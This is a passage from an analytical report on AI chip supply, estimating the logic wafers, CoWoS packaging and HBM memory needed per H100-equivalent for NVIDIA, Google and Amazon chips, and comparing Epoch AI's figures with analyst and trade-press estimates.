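| Chip | Logic wafers per 1,000 H100e | CoWoS wafers per 1,000 H100e | GB of HBM per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 28.6 | 34.4 | 82 |
| H200 | 28.6 | 34.4 | 145 |
| B200 | 24.3 | 27.8 | 85 |
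| B300 | 24.3 | 27.8 | 128 |
| Rubin | 7.5 | 9.7 | 36 |
| Rubin, counted at 16 bits | 16.5 | 21.4 | 80 |

Blackwell saved surprisingly little manufacturing capacity per H100e. On that basis, a B200 needs about 15% less logic and 19% less packaging than an H100, but slightly more memory. Ordering B300s instead of B200s adds no H100e at 8 bits but takes 50% more memory.

At 8 bits, Rubin needs less than half as much wafer area, packaging and memory per H100e as an H100 does. At 16 bits it needs 2.2 times as much of each as at 8 bits, which brings its memory per H100e to about the same level as an H100's. Rubin's logic wafers come from the 3-nanometre lines, so the wafers it saves on the 5-nanometre lines don't help to produce it.

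Yields matter most for the logic column. A thousand B200s need about 126 logic wafers at the bottom of both yield ranges (40% for dies, 65% for packaging) and 49 at the top. The memory needed per B200 varies only from 202 to 295 GB.

Two outside figures, both from Epoch AI, can be used to check the estimate of packages per wafer. Its cost model assumes shipments of 4.5 to 5 million Blackwells, which would use 310,000 to 350,000 CoWoS wafers at 16 packages per wafer and a 90% yield. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA used 377,000 CoWoS wafers for all its chips in 2025, which leaves a plausible number for the older Hopper generation.

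A forecast from the bank UBS fits less well. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*, reports that UBS expects NVIDIA to need 678,000 CoWoS wafers and produce 7.4 million GPUs in 2026, or about 11 GPUs per wafer. The tables give estimates of 14.4 working Blackwells or 11.7 working Rubins per wafer. Timing could explain some of the gap, since wafers used late in 2026 go into chips that NVIDIA sells in 2027. But if UBS's ratio is right, the CoWoS loads in the table are too low, by up to a third for Blackwell.

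### Measuring supply

To find what share of the world's capacity a given number of chips would use, an auditor needs an estimate of that capacity in the same units.

For logic, TSMC reports the share of its wafer revenue from each process, and Epoch AI divides the revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI assumes TSMC has 90% of the world's advanced capacity, which gives 445,000 worldwide. The same method gives about 3.8 million wafers for all of 2025 for the 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre families combined.

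TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI takes analysts' estimates for the end of each year and draws a straight line between them. The estimates are 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Adding up the months gives about 660,000 wafers for 2025. Multiplying the year-end rate of 70,000 by 12 would give 840,000, which is 27% too high because TSMC reached that rate only in December.

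HBM supply figures are in dollars. Micron put the whole market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates each quarter's total by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share.

| Share of world supply | Four US designers, 2024 | Four US designers, 2025 | NVIDIA, 2024 | NVIDIA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 7% | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| CoWoS wafers | over 80% | 87% | 53% | 59% |
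| HBM, by value | 66% | 90% | 46% | 69% |

The 2024 CoWoS figure for the four designers is a calculation from Epoch AI's wafer estimates for NVIDIA, AMD and Google, without Amazon.

Epoch AI's publications give different logic shares for 2025. The explorer's launch article gave about 11%, and another analysis gives about 12%. That analysis measures supply from September 2024 to August 2025, when the world made only 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers. Both shares correspond to an estimated use of about 380,000 to 400,000 wafers by the designers, so most of the difference comes from the supply figure. The 10% from the current methodology is the better figure to use because it matches use and supply quarter by quarter.

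A 10% share for the AI designers leaves 90% that other customers may have used. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers combined.

### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to 83–86% for the rest of 2025. Over the same period, their share of HBM rose from about 64% to 97%.

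TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity during 2025, which eased the packaging constraint, but each CoWoS wafer also began to carry more memory. A wafer of 30 H100s holds 2,400 GB, while a wafer of 16 B300s holds about 4,600 GB. In Epoch AI's totals, NVIDIA's use of CoWoS wafers doubled from 187,000 in 2024 to 377,000 in 2025, while its spending on HBM rose 2.9-fold, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion.

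China accounts for part of the change. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before US export controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that December. Epoch AI values those stacks at $1.3 to $1.7 billion, about a fifth of that quarter's world market, assuming they were older 16 GB stacks priced at $12 to $15 per gigabyte. After the controls began, the share of HBM going to buyers other than the four US designers fell from 36% to 15% in one quarter.

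The jump in the US designers' share in early 2025 therefore overstates how much the shortage worsened, because some of the memory went to American buyers instead of Chinese ones. SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year, which is stronger evidence of a shortage.

Memory is also the largest component cost. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM made up about $20 billion of the increase. By Epoch AI's estimate, memory rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, though the later figure could be anywhere from 54% to 73% if every cost varies at once. Packaging fell from 19% to 15% even though it was the scarcest input for part of that time, so an input's share of costs is a poor guide to whether it limits production.

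### What dollar figures hide about memory

If a memory market grows from $18 billion to $35 billion while the average price per gigabyte rises by 20%, revenue grows 1.9-fold but the number of gigabytes sold grows only 1.6-fold. Prices also differ between memory generations and between contracts. Epoch AI assumes $14 to $17 per gigabyte for the B200's memory, so its 192 GB can count as anywhere from about $2,700 to $3,300.

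Errors in assumed prices can also distort the designers' share of supply. Epoch AI calculates the designers' memory use by multiplying gigabytes by an assumed price, but it bases supply on the memory makers' revenue. If the assumed prices were 10% too high, the true share for 2025 would be 82% instead of 90%.

HBM spending is likely to become a less reliable guide to how much memory is bought. Ordinary memory has risen so much in price that it is now about as profitable as HBM, according to Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. They expect AI companies to have to pay more for additional HBM, mainly in contracts for 2027. The HBM market could then grow by billions of dollars without a matching increase in the amount of memory sold.

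Physical units avoid this problem, but they don't all grow at the same rate. Epoch AI also tracks HBM by total bandwidth shipped. Based on figures in SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*, memory capacity per GPU rose 3.6-fold from the H100 to the B300, from 80 to 288 GB, while bandwidth rose only about 2.4-fold, from 3.4 to 8 terabytes per second. An auditor who used bandwidth growth to forecast memory production would underestimate the gigabytes needed.

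Counting gigabytes can also mislead, because newer memory takes more factory capacity per gigabyte. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs roughly three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary memory, and that the ratio could approach four with HBM4. A Rubin and a B300 both hold 288 GB, but the Rubin uses HBM4, so its memory could need up to a third more wafer capacity. Comparisons across generations work best when gigabytes are forecast separately for each generation and then converted into memory wafers.

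### Lags between components and sales

Factories use the inputs for a chip weeks or months before anyone buys it. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale, and that packaging begins and takes up the memory about 8 weeks before. A quarter has 13 weeks, so Epoch AI assigns 10/13 of the logic wafers (77%) to the quarter before the sale and the rest to the quarter of the sale. For packaging and memory, it assigns two thirds to the earlier quarter:

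CoWoS and HBM used in a quarter = ⅓ × that quarter's sales + ⅔ × the next quarter's sales

Suppose a company sells 1 million chips in one quarter and 1.5 million in the next. In the first quarter, factories complete the logic wafers for about 1.38 million chips and use the packaging and memory for about 1.33 million. An auditor who estimated that quarter's wafer output from its sales would get a figure 28% too low. The gap is larger when sales grow faster and disappears when sales are flat.

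Epoch AI's publications use different lags for logic wafers: 10 weeks in the current methodology, 12 in the explorer's FAQ and 16 in the analysis with the 12% share. The right lag depends on which event the auditor wants to date. TSMC records revenue when it ships finished wafers, so a supply estimate based on revenue needs the time from completion to sale. An auditor who wants to know when the factory was making the wafers has to add the weeks spent making them.

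A practice called die banking can make the gap much longer. Patel and colleagues describe how NVIDIA ordered H100 wafers in 2023 well before TSMC could package them, so TSMC stored them almost finished. TSMC could record the revenue only after completing the last few steps. Die banking makes logic output look smoother than it was and lets chip production rise for a while without new logic capacity.

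### Chips and parts in inventory

Sales figures also exclude chips that a company has made but not sold. At the end of January 2026, NVIDIA held $21.4 billion of inventory, made up of $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Companies record inventory at what it cost to make, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by assigning 70–80% of the total to GPUs and dividing by an estimated manufacturing cost per chip.

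Converting the value of an inventory into a chip count requires the manufacturing cost per chip, not the selling price. Reuters reported that NVIDIA held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's estimated cost of $3,480 each, they are worth about $2.4 billion on the balance sheet. Dividing that sum by a selling price of, say, $30,000 would give only about 80,000 chips.

Epoch AI's method passes one such test. When the US restricted H20 sales in April 2025, NVIDIA wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing that by the estimated cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches separate reports. Epoch AI includes these chips in demand, although NVIDIA never sold them, because they had already used wafers, packaging and memory.

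Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of NVIDIA's unfinished chips had reached packaging and so had used all three inputs, while the rest had used only logic wafers. It also treats half of the raw materials as HBM that NVIDIA bought in advance. These assumptions affect the 97% share of HBM in late 2025, because that figure assigns most of the year-end stock to one quarter. NVIDIA counted that stock in late January, so some of the memory probably belongs to 2026.

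The US requires companies that want to sell H200s to China to show that the exports won't reduce the capacity available to American customers, and the loads per chip help to check this. By the estimates above, 700,000 H200s use about 20,000 logic wafers, 24,000 CoWoS wafers and 102 million GB of memory. That is enough memory for about 320,000 B300s, and enough wafers and packaging for slightly more. Those B300s equal about 0.8 million H100e, compared with 0.7 million for the H200s. Selling chips that already exist doesn't reduce American buyers' future supply, but making 700,000 more would reduce it by about 0.8 million H100e if memory were the limit.

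### Checks against outside estimates

Epoch AI compares its results with those of the bank JP Morgan and the research firms TrendForce, SemiAnalysis and Global Semi Research.

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research), 96,000 (JP Morgan, for Broadcom) |
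| TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, 2025 | 1.28 million | 1.19 million (SemiAnalysis) |
| NVIDIA's share of HBM by value, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |
| AMD's share of HBM by value, 2025 | 7% | 10% (TrendForce) |

Most of the estimates agree to within about 10%. The largest gap is for Google in 2024, where JP Morgan estimates 70,000 CoWoS wafers and Epoch AI estimates 51,000. JP Morgan counts everything that Broadcom packages, which may include chips for other companies such as Meta.

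The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates aren't fully independent. Epoch AI takes some of its CoWoS capacity figures from the website SemiWiki and then compares its results with SemiWiki's figures for AMD and Google. Analysts may also rely on the same rumours about yields and prices, so their estimates could all be wrong in the same way.

Wafer prices are a particular weak point. Epoch AI uses a fixed price for each process, and suggests this may partly explain why its count of 3-nanometre wafers is higher than SemiAnalysis's. Shilov's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* reports a Morgan Stanley projection that the B200 would need 220,000 wafers and bring in $5.84 billion, or about $26,500 per wafer. Epoch AI's central price for that process is $18,500. Morgan Stanley's revenue figure may cover more than the bare wafer. But if real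 prices are higher than Epoch AI assumes, the world makes fewer advanced wafers than Epoch AI estimates, and AI's share of them is larger.

Epoch AI acknowledges other weaknesses in its estimates. It infers chip sales from company revenue, so any error in the sales figures carries through to all three inputs. It estimates die sizes, yields and packages per wafer from public information. It has no inventory data for Google and Amazon, so it probably underestimates their use, especially of HBM.

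The "Other" row in Epoch AI's tables is whatever remains after subtracting the four designers' estimated use from estimated supply, so it combines other customers' demand, unused capacity, suppliers' stocks and estimation error. Epoch AI considers the yearly totals more reliable than the quarterly ones. In its simulations for 2025, the four designers' use exceeded total HBM supply about 5% of the time and almost never exceeded total CoWoS supply.

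### Packaging and 3-nanometre wafers in 2026

Epoch AI's component data end with the fourth quarter of 2025, so figures for 2026 have to come from analysts and the trade press. By those figures, TSMC appears to be expanding packaging faster than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI's benchmark for the end of 2026 is 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month. In March, Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, gave TSMC's target as 125,000. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a TrendForce range of 120,000 to 140,000, with the supply shortfall narrowing from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by the end.

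NVIDIA's share depends on which of these figures is used. If capacity starts the year at 70,000 wafers a month, the 678,000 wafers UBS expects NVIDIA to need are about 66% of the year's supply using Epoch AI's benchmark and 55% using TrendForce's.

The packaging shortage is easing, but capacity is still scarce. In July, TSMC's chief executive C.C. Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that it was still short in September, along with 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers. New packaging equipment takes up to eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

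Larger packages could tighten packaging supply again. A version of Rubin Ultra with four computing dies would cover 7.5 to 8 times the reticle limit, so a wafer would hold only about half as many Rubin Ultras as Rubins. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relays an April report that NVIDIA now planned to use two dies for this reason. NVIDIA's rack names are based on the four-die design, so an auditor should check the final chip before converting Rubin Ultras into wafers.

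Advanced logic has changed the most since the end of Epoch AI's data. NVIDIA's Rubin, Google's latest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3-nanometre processes. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TrendForce puts the share at 36% in 2026, up from 5% in 2025.

The 36% and 60% figures may differ partly because Chiam and colleagues include the processors and networking chips that go into AI servers. Neither figure is comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, which is a share of the 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre families combined. By either estimate, AI now uses a large share of the most advanced wafers.

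Chiam and colleagues think the shortage of 3-nanometre wafers now limits AI chip production more than packaging does, and that TSMC plans its CoWoS expansion around the number of wafers available. TSMC has to build factory space first, so it can't add enough capacity within two years. The quickest source of extra wafers is therefore those allocated to other customers. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their 437,000 wafers for 2026, TSMC could make about 0.7 million more Rubins, provided enough memory and packaging were available.

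We can also check the logic formula against that estimate. A quarter of 437,000 is about 109,000 wafers, so Chiam and colleagues expect roughly 6.4 Rubins per wafer. The formula gives about 15 with a 60% die yield and a 90% packaging yield. Lowering the die yield alone would bring that down to 6.4 only if the yield were around 25%. A more likely explanation is that each Rubin needs other 3-nanometre silicon besides its two computing dies. Its companion Vera processor and the NVLink switch use the same process family, and valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2* describes separate small dies in the package for input and output.

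An auditor checking whether the world can build a given number of Rubin systems should therefore allow for up to 2.4 times as many 3-nanometre wafers as the formula gives for the computing dies alone. If NVIDIA makes 3.7 million Rubins in 2026, half of the UBS forecast for all NVIDIA GPUs, the computing dies would take about 245,000 wafers, and the upper figure would be about 580,000. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) puts TSMC's capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, or about 2 million a year. The computing dies alone would use about 12% of that, and the upper figure is about 29%.

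TechNode also reports that TSMC planned to raise 3-nanometre prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026. Extending Epoch AI's supply method into that period therefore requires an updated price. Dividing TSMC's revenue by the old price of $20,000 per wafer would overstate the number of wafers made by up to 15% and understate AI's share of them.

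## Accounting for TPUs, Trainium and other custom chips

TSMC makes and packages Google's and Amazon's custom chips as well as NVIDIA's, and all of them use memory from the same few suppliers. A scenario that adds a million custom chips to the world's stock therefore has to account for the wafers, packaging and memory they took from other buyers. Counting each one as one H100 would also be wrong, because custom chips differ from the H100, and from one another, in speed, memory and size.

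### Rates and memory

Google's sixth-generation TPU, the v6e (also called Trillium), has two 8-bit rates. Google Cloud lists 1,836 trillion operations per second in INT8 (whole-number) format, which makes the chip worth 0.93 H100e. But the *TPU Hardware Reference* for JAX, a programming library that Google develops, gives only about 920 trillion in FP8 (floating-point) format, the same as at 16 bits. Developers mostly train models in floating-point formats, so a v6e is worth about 0.46 H100e for 8-bit training. Epoch AI uses the higher figure.

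The TPU v7, or Ironwood, performs 4,600 trillion FP8 operations per second, which is 2.3 H100e. Its gain over the v6e is 2.5-fold by Epoch AI's rule and fivefold in FP8. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* advertises four times the performance per chip, which matches neither figure.

JAX gives its figures per core, and Ironwood has two cores. An auditor who took the listed 2,300 trillion FLOP/s for the whole chip would rate it at only 1.2 H100e. The two cores' listed memory adds up to 206 GB, whereas The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives 192 GB. Both describe the same amount of memory, but the first counts gigabytes in powers of ten and the second in powers of two. Chip makers normally quote HBM the second way, so 192 is the number to compare with other chips.

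Google's eighth TPU generation has a training chip, the 8t, and an inference chip, the 8i. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists 4-bit peaks of 12.6 petaFLOP/s for the 8t and 10.1 for the 8i, but no 8-bit rates. It also says that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the throughput of the 8t's matrix units, which implies 6.3 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, or 3.2 H100e. The 8t's TPP is 12,600 × 4 = 50,400, which is also 3.2 times the H100's.

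The 8i is harder to rate. xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* infers about 10 petaFLOP/s per chip at 8 bits from a figure that Google published for a whole pod (a group of directly connected chips) and labelled FP8. The chip's 4-bit peak is the same number, so either one of the labels is wrong or the 8i is no faster at 4 bits than at 8.

The 4-bit label fits better with Google's other statements. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, describes the 8t as the chip with more compute throughput, but an 8i running at 10.1 petaFLOP/s in FP8 would be 60% faster than the 8t. It would also have less memory per H100e, 56 GB against the 8t's 68, although Google said at the Hot Chips conference that inference, which the 8i is built for, needs more memory per unit of compute, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). If the 8i, like the 8t, runs half as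 fast at 8 bits as at 4, its FP8 rate is about 5 petaFLOP/s, or 2.6 H100e.

Epoch AI puts Amazon's Trainium2 at about 66% of an H100's computing rate, with half the memory of a B200. Amazon rates Trainium3, the chip's successor, at 2.52 petaFLOP/s in FP8, with 144 GB of memory.

| Chip | 8-bit rate, petaFLOP/s | H100e | HBM, GB | TSMC process family | GB of HBM per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
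| TPU v6e | 1.8 (INT8) | 0.93 | 32 | 5 nm | 34 |
| TPU v7 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 192 | 3 nm | 83 |
| TPU 8t | 6.3 (implied) | 3.2 | 216 | 3 nm | 68 |
| TPU 8i | 5.0 (implied) | 2.6 | 288 | 3 nm | 113 |
| Trainium2 | 1.3 | 0.66 | 96 | 5 nm | 145 |
| Trainium3 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 144 | 3 nm | 113 |

The last column leaves out memory lost in packaging. On the same basis, an H100 has 80 GB per H100e, a B300 has 114 and a Rubin has 33.

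Sources disagree about which process TSMC uses to make the newest TPUs. The table follows Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*, which reports that both are made on 3-nanometre lines. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that at least the computing dies are 2-nanometre. If the second article is right, these TPUs don't compete with Rubin for 3-nanometre wafers.

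Google Cloud has announced a TPU 8i Max with double the compute of an 8i, so "8i" in a later document could refer to a chip worth 2.6 H100e or one worth 5.1.

### What a million chips means

A million of these custom chips can equal anything from 0.66 million H100e, if they are Trainium2s, to 3.2 million, if they are TPU 8ts. The memory they need varies ninefold, from 32 million GB for the TPU v6e to 288 million GB for the TPU 8i.

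In October 2025, Amazon confirmed that nearly 500,000 Trainium2s were in place at Project Rainier, the group of data centres it built for the AI company Anthropic, and it planned to have a million by the end of the year. A million Trainium2s come to 660,000 H100e, so recording them as a million H100e overstates the computing power by half.

The name "Project Rainier" is ambiguous. Amazon often uses it for one campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI estimates had about 714,000 Trainium2s in late December, or 470,000 H100e. Adding a second campus in Mississippi brings the total to just over a million chips, or 680,000 H100e.

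Announcements about TPUs often leave out the generation. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Meta will rent 500,000 to 800,000 TPUs by 2027 if early tests go well. That would be 0.5 to 0.7 million H100e if the chips are v6e, 1.2 to 1.9 million if they are Ironwood, and 1.6 to 2.5 million if they are 8t. The auditor should report the whole range, 0.5 to 2.5 million H100e, unless the delivery dates show which generation Meta would rent.

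Epoch AI's total at the beginning of 2026 left out Trainium3 because the chip was too new. Epoch AI cites a Morgan Stanley forecast, then a year old, that TSMC would make about 180,000 Trainium3s in 2025. Those would add roughly 230,000 H100e to the 920,000 from the 1.4 million Trainium2s that Amazon disclosed.

### What custom chips take from the shared supply

Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs used about 13% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, or 81,000 wafers, and 8% of the world's HBM by value. Amazon's HBM share was 6%, but its packaging share has to be inferred. The four US designers together used 87% of capacity, and subtracting NVIDIA's 58.5%, Google's 13% and AMD's 8.6% leaves about 7% for Amazon.

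| Designer, 2025 | Share of CoWoS | Share of HBM by value | HBM share ÷ CoWoS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 59% | 69% | 1.2 |
| Google | 13% | 8% | 0.6 |
| Amazon | 7% | 6% | 0.9 |

For each unit of packaging, Google used about half as much memory as NVIDIA, partly because its TPU v6e has only 32 GB. The true gap is probably smaller, since the estimates for Google and Amazon leave out memory held in inventory. TrendForce estimates slightly higher shares of the HBM market for both companies, at 9% for Google and 8% for Amazon.

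We can use these figures to work out how much packaging a Trainium2 needs. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's volumes rose from 210,000 chips in the first quarter of 2025 to 335,000 in the fourth, and projects about 390,000 for the next quarter. Given the usual lag between packaging and sale, this implies that factories packaged about 1.2 million chips during 2025. Amazon's 7% share is about 45,000 wafers, so each wafer yielded roughly 27 chips, or 18 H100e.

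At that rate, Trainium2 needs about 57 CoWoS wafers per 1,000 H100e, compared with 34 for the H100 and 28 for the B300. The subtraction makes this estimate imprecise. A share of 6% would give 49 wafers, and 8% would give 65. In either case, a million Trainium2s use about as much packaging as a million H100s, and 20% more memory, but supply two thirds of the computing power.

A separate check supports the memory figure. At 96 GB each, 1.2 million Trainium2s need about 119 million GB of memory, including packaging losses. Epoch AI assumes the B200's memory costs $14 to $17 per gigabyte. At that price, the Trainium2 memory would cost $1.7 to $2.0 billion, or 5–6% of the $35 billion market.

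Suppose that memory limits production, as it seems to have done in late 2025, and that memory not used in custom chips would have gone into B300s. A million Ironwoods supply 2.3 million H100e. Their 192 million GB of memory could have gone into 667,000 B300s worth 1.7 million H100e, so making the Ironwoods adds 0.6 million to the world's total. A million Trainium2s supply 0.66 million H100e, but their memory could have gone into B300s worth 0.84 million, so making them lowers the total by about 0.2 million.

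Making Ironwoods instead of Rubins also lowers the total. The same amount of memory would supply Rubins worth 5.9 million H100e at 8 bits, or about 4.4 million if HBM4 takes a third more factory capacity per gigabyte. Google still has good reasons to make TPUs, including their price and its control over the design. But a scenario can't add the full 2.3 million H100e to a forecast that already assumes NVIDIA will use all the available memory.

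The case for counting custom chips as extra supply is stronger for packaging than for memory, because packaging is less interchangeable. TPUs and Trainium use CoWoS-S, and Blackwell uses CoWoS-L. Epoch AI cites industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L stayed scarce. Some of the packaging that Google and Amazon used then would probably not have helped NVIDIA make more Blackwells, although their chips still needed scarce memory.

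### Google's pod comparison

When Google announced the 8t in April 2026, Vahdat wrote that an 8t pod delivered 121 exaFLOP/s (121,000 petaFLOP/s), nearly three times the compute of a previous-generation pod. The text of the announcement omits the number format, but i-SCOOP relays the comparison as a 2.8-fold rise in 4-bit exaFLOP/s, from 42.5 to 121.

Of the two pod figures, only the 8t's 121 exaFLOP/s is a 4-bit rate. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* lists the Ironwood pod's 42.5 exaFLOP/s as FP8, and SemiAnalysis confirms that Ironwood has no native 4-bit arithmetic. Multiplying chip counts by per-chip rates gives the same result. The Ironwood pod's 9,216 chips make 42.4 exaFLOP/s at their 8-bit rate of 4.6 petaFLOP/s each, while the 8t pod's 9,600 chips reach 121 exaFLOP/s only at their 4-bit rate of 12.6 petaFLOP/s each.

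| | Ironwood pod | TPU 8t pod | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1.04 |
| Advertised rate, exaFLOP/s | 42.5 (8-bit) | 121 (4-bit) | 2.8 |
| 8-bit rate, exaFLOP/s | 42.5 | 60.5 | 1.4 |
| H100e at 8 bits | 21,500 | 30,600 | 1.4 |
| HBM, millions of GB | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Measured in the same number format, the new pod is 1.4 times as fast as the old one, because each chip is 1.37 times as fast and the pod has 4% more chips. The remaining factor of two comes from the change of format. Dividing 121 exaFLOP/s by the H100's 8-bit rate would give 61,100 H100e per pod, twice the correct figure.

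Google's comparison isn't baseless. Ironwood has to do 4-bit work on its 8-bit units, so the 2.8-fold gain is real for a job that runs entirely in 4-bit arithmetic. But training jobs don't, and ServeTheHome notes that not all functions map to the format. If 15% of the operations stay at 16 bits, as in the 4-bit training runs that NVIDIA and others have reported, the 8t pod is about 2.3 times as fast as the Ironwood pod. (This assumes that the 8t's 16-bit rate is half its 8-bit rate, since Google hasn't published either.)

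Google also leaves out the number format in its claims about larger clusters. Gupta and Mugazambi write that one network can link over 134,000 TPU 8t chips and deliver more than 1,700 exaFLOP/s. That works out to 12.6 petaFLOP/s per chip, so the total is 4-bit. The cluster is therefore equivalent to about 430,000 H100e, half the 860,000 that results from treating the total as 8-bit.

Ironwood's publicity also compared figures in different number formats. The Next Web reports that an Ironwood pod has more than 24 times the capacity of El Capitan, a US government supercomputer. El Capitan's official rating is for 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower than the 8-bit arithmetic used for the pod's figure.

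### Broadcom, MediaTek and other design partners

Google designs the overall architecture of a TPU, but Broadcom turns it into a physical chip and places the orders with TSMC. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, gets similar help from Marvell and Alchip. An analyst who sorts TSMC's packaging orders by customer may therefore find TPU orders under Broadcom, with no entry for Google.

Epoch AI assigns all of this demand to Google and Amazon. JP Morgan's 96,000 CoWoS wafers for Broadcom in 2025 are mostly the same wafers as Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google. Adding the two figures would give 177,000 wafers, about 27% of the world's capacity, when the true share is closer to 13–15%.

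An estimate of TPU demand based on Broadcom alone would leave out the chips made through MediaTek, Google's second partner. Tom's Hardware reports that MediaTek joined the TPU programme in December 2025 and is understood to be designing the 8i, while Broadcom designs the 8t. MediaTek reportedly booked 20,000 CoWoS wafers at first, and this could grow to 150,000 by 2027. If an 8i package is about the size of a Blackwell, which also has eight memory stacks, the first booking is enough for about 310,000 chips, or 0.8 million H100e. At 150,000 wafers, it would be enough for about 2.3 million chips, or 6 million H100e, a tenth of what Dean projects for the whole world in 2027.

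Broadcom has also reported starting v8i shipments, so some 8i chips may not belong in MediaTek's row. The same chip can appear under several names. Ironwood is the v7 in most tables, but some analysts used to call it the v6p. Before Google announced the 8t and 8i, SemiAnalysis called the next generation TPUv8AX and TPUv8X, or Sunfish and Zebrafish.

Revenue figures need the same care as wafer counts. Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of AI chip revenue for its second fiscal quarter of 2026. Epoch AI removes 40% for networking products and assumes that Google accounts for 85% of the rest, which leaves $5.5 billion for TPUs. Dividing the full $10.7 billion by the price of a TPU would nearly double the chip count. The 85% share is also uncertain. HSBC forecast 78% for 2026 because Broadcom is starting to make chips for other companies too. Using 78% instead would lower the TPU count by 8%.

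### Spending per H100e

Dollars spent on TPUs and on NVIDIA chips aren't directly comparable, because the prices include different profits. On average, about three quarters of the price of an NVIDIA chip is NVIDIA's profit. Google and Amazon didn't sell their chips, so Epoch AI values them at what the companies paid their manufacturing partners. That price includes the partner's margin, around 60% for Broadcom, but no profit for Google or Amazon, which earn their money later by renting out or using the chips.

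| Chip | Price | Price per H100e | Manufacturing cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | about $26,000 | $26,000 | $3,500 |
| B200 | $33,000–42,000 | about $15,000 | $2,500 |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | $4,400 | $1,900 |
| TPU v7 | $12,000 | $5,200 | $2,200 |
| Trainium2 | $4,000 | $6,100 | no estimate |

The per-H100e figures are calculated from Epoch AI's central estimates. On those estimates, an H100e costs almost three times as much to buy in a B200 as in an Ironwood, but only about 15% more to manufacture. Most of the price gap is profit, which doesn't use any wafers, packaging or memory.

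Spending shares therefore understate custom chips' share of computing power. In Epoch AI's data for the fourth quarter of 2025, the v6e and Trainium2 together accounted for 5% of spending on AI chips but 11% of the computing power measured by TPP.

AI 2027's forecast shows the same effect. Dean divided each company's estimated 2024 spending on AI servers by the H100e it acquired. The result was $22,000 per H100e for Google and $36,000 to $39,000 for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI. Dean attributes the difference to Google's in-house TPUs. An auditor who converted Google's $22 billion at Microsoft's rate would get about 560,000 H100e instead of Dean's 1 million.

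The advantage is smaller here than in chip prices because the spending covers whole servers and Google also buys NVIDIA chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid Broadcom $7 to $7.5 billion for TPUs in 2024, about a third of the $22 billion.

Dean expected the gap in cost per H100e to nearly close in 2025, with Google at $20,000 and the others at $22,000 to $23,000. In Epoch AI's chip prices, the gap widened instead. In 2024, an H100 cost about $28,000, a little over twice what Google paid per H100e for its TPU v5p. By 2025, a B200 cost more than three times as much per H100e as a TPU v6e. Dean may therefore have projected too few H100e for Google in 2025, unless Google spent most of its budget on NVIDIA chips or on equipment other than chips.

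Chip counts estimated from spending also depend on the assumed price of a TPU. According to Epoch AI, most price estimates for Ironwood are $12,000 or $13,000, but one research firm estimated $8,000. At $8,000, the same spending would buy 50% more chips than at $12,000.

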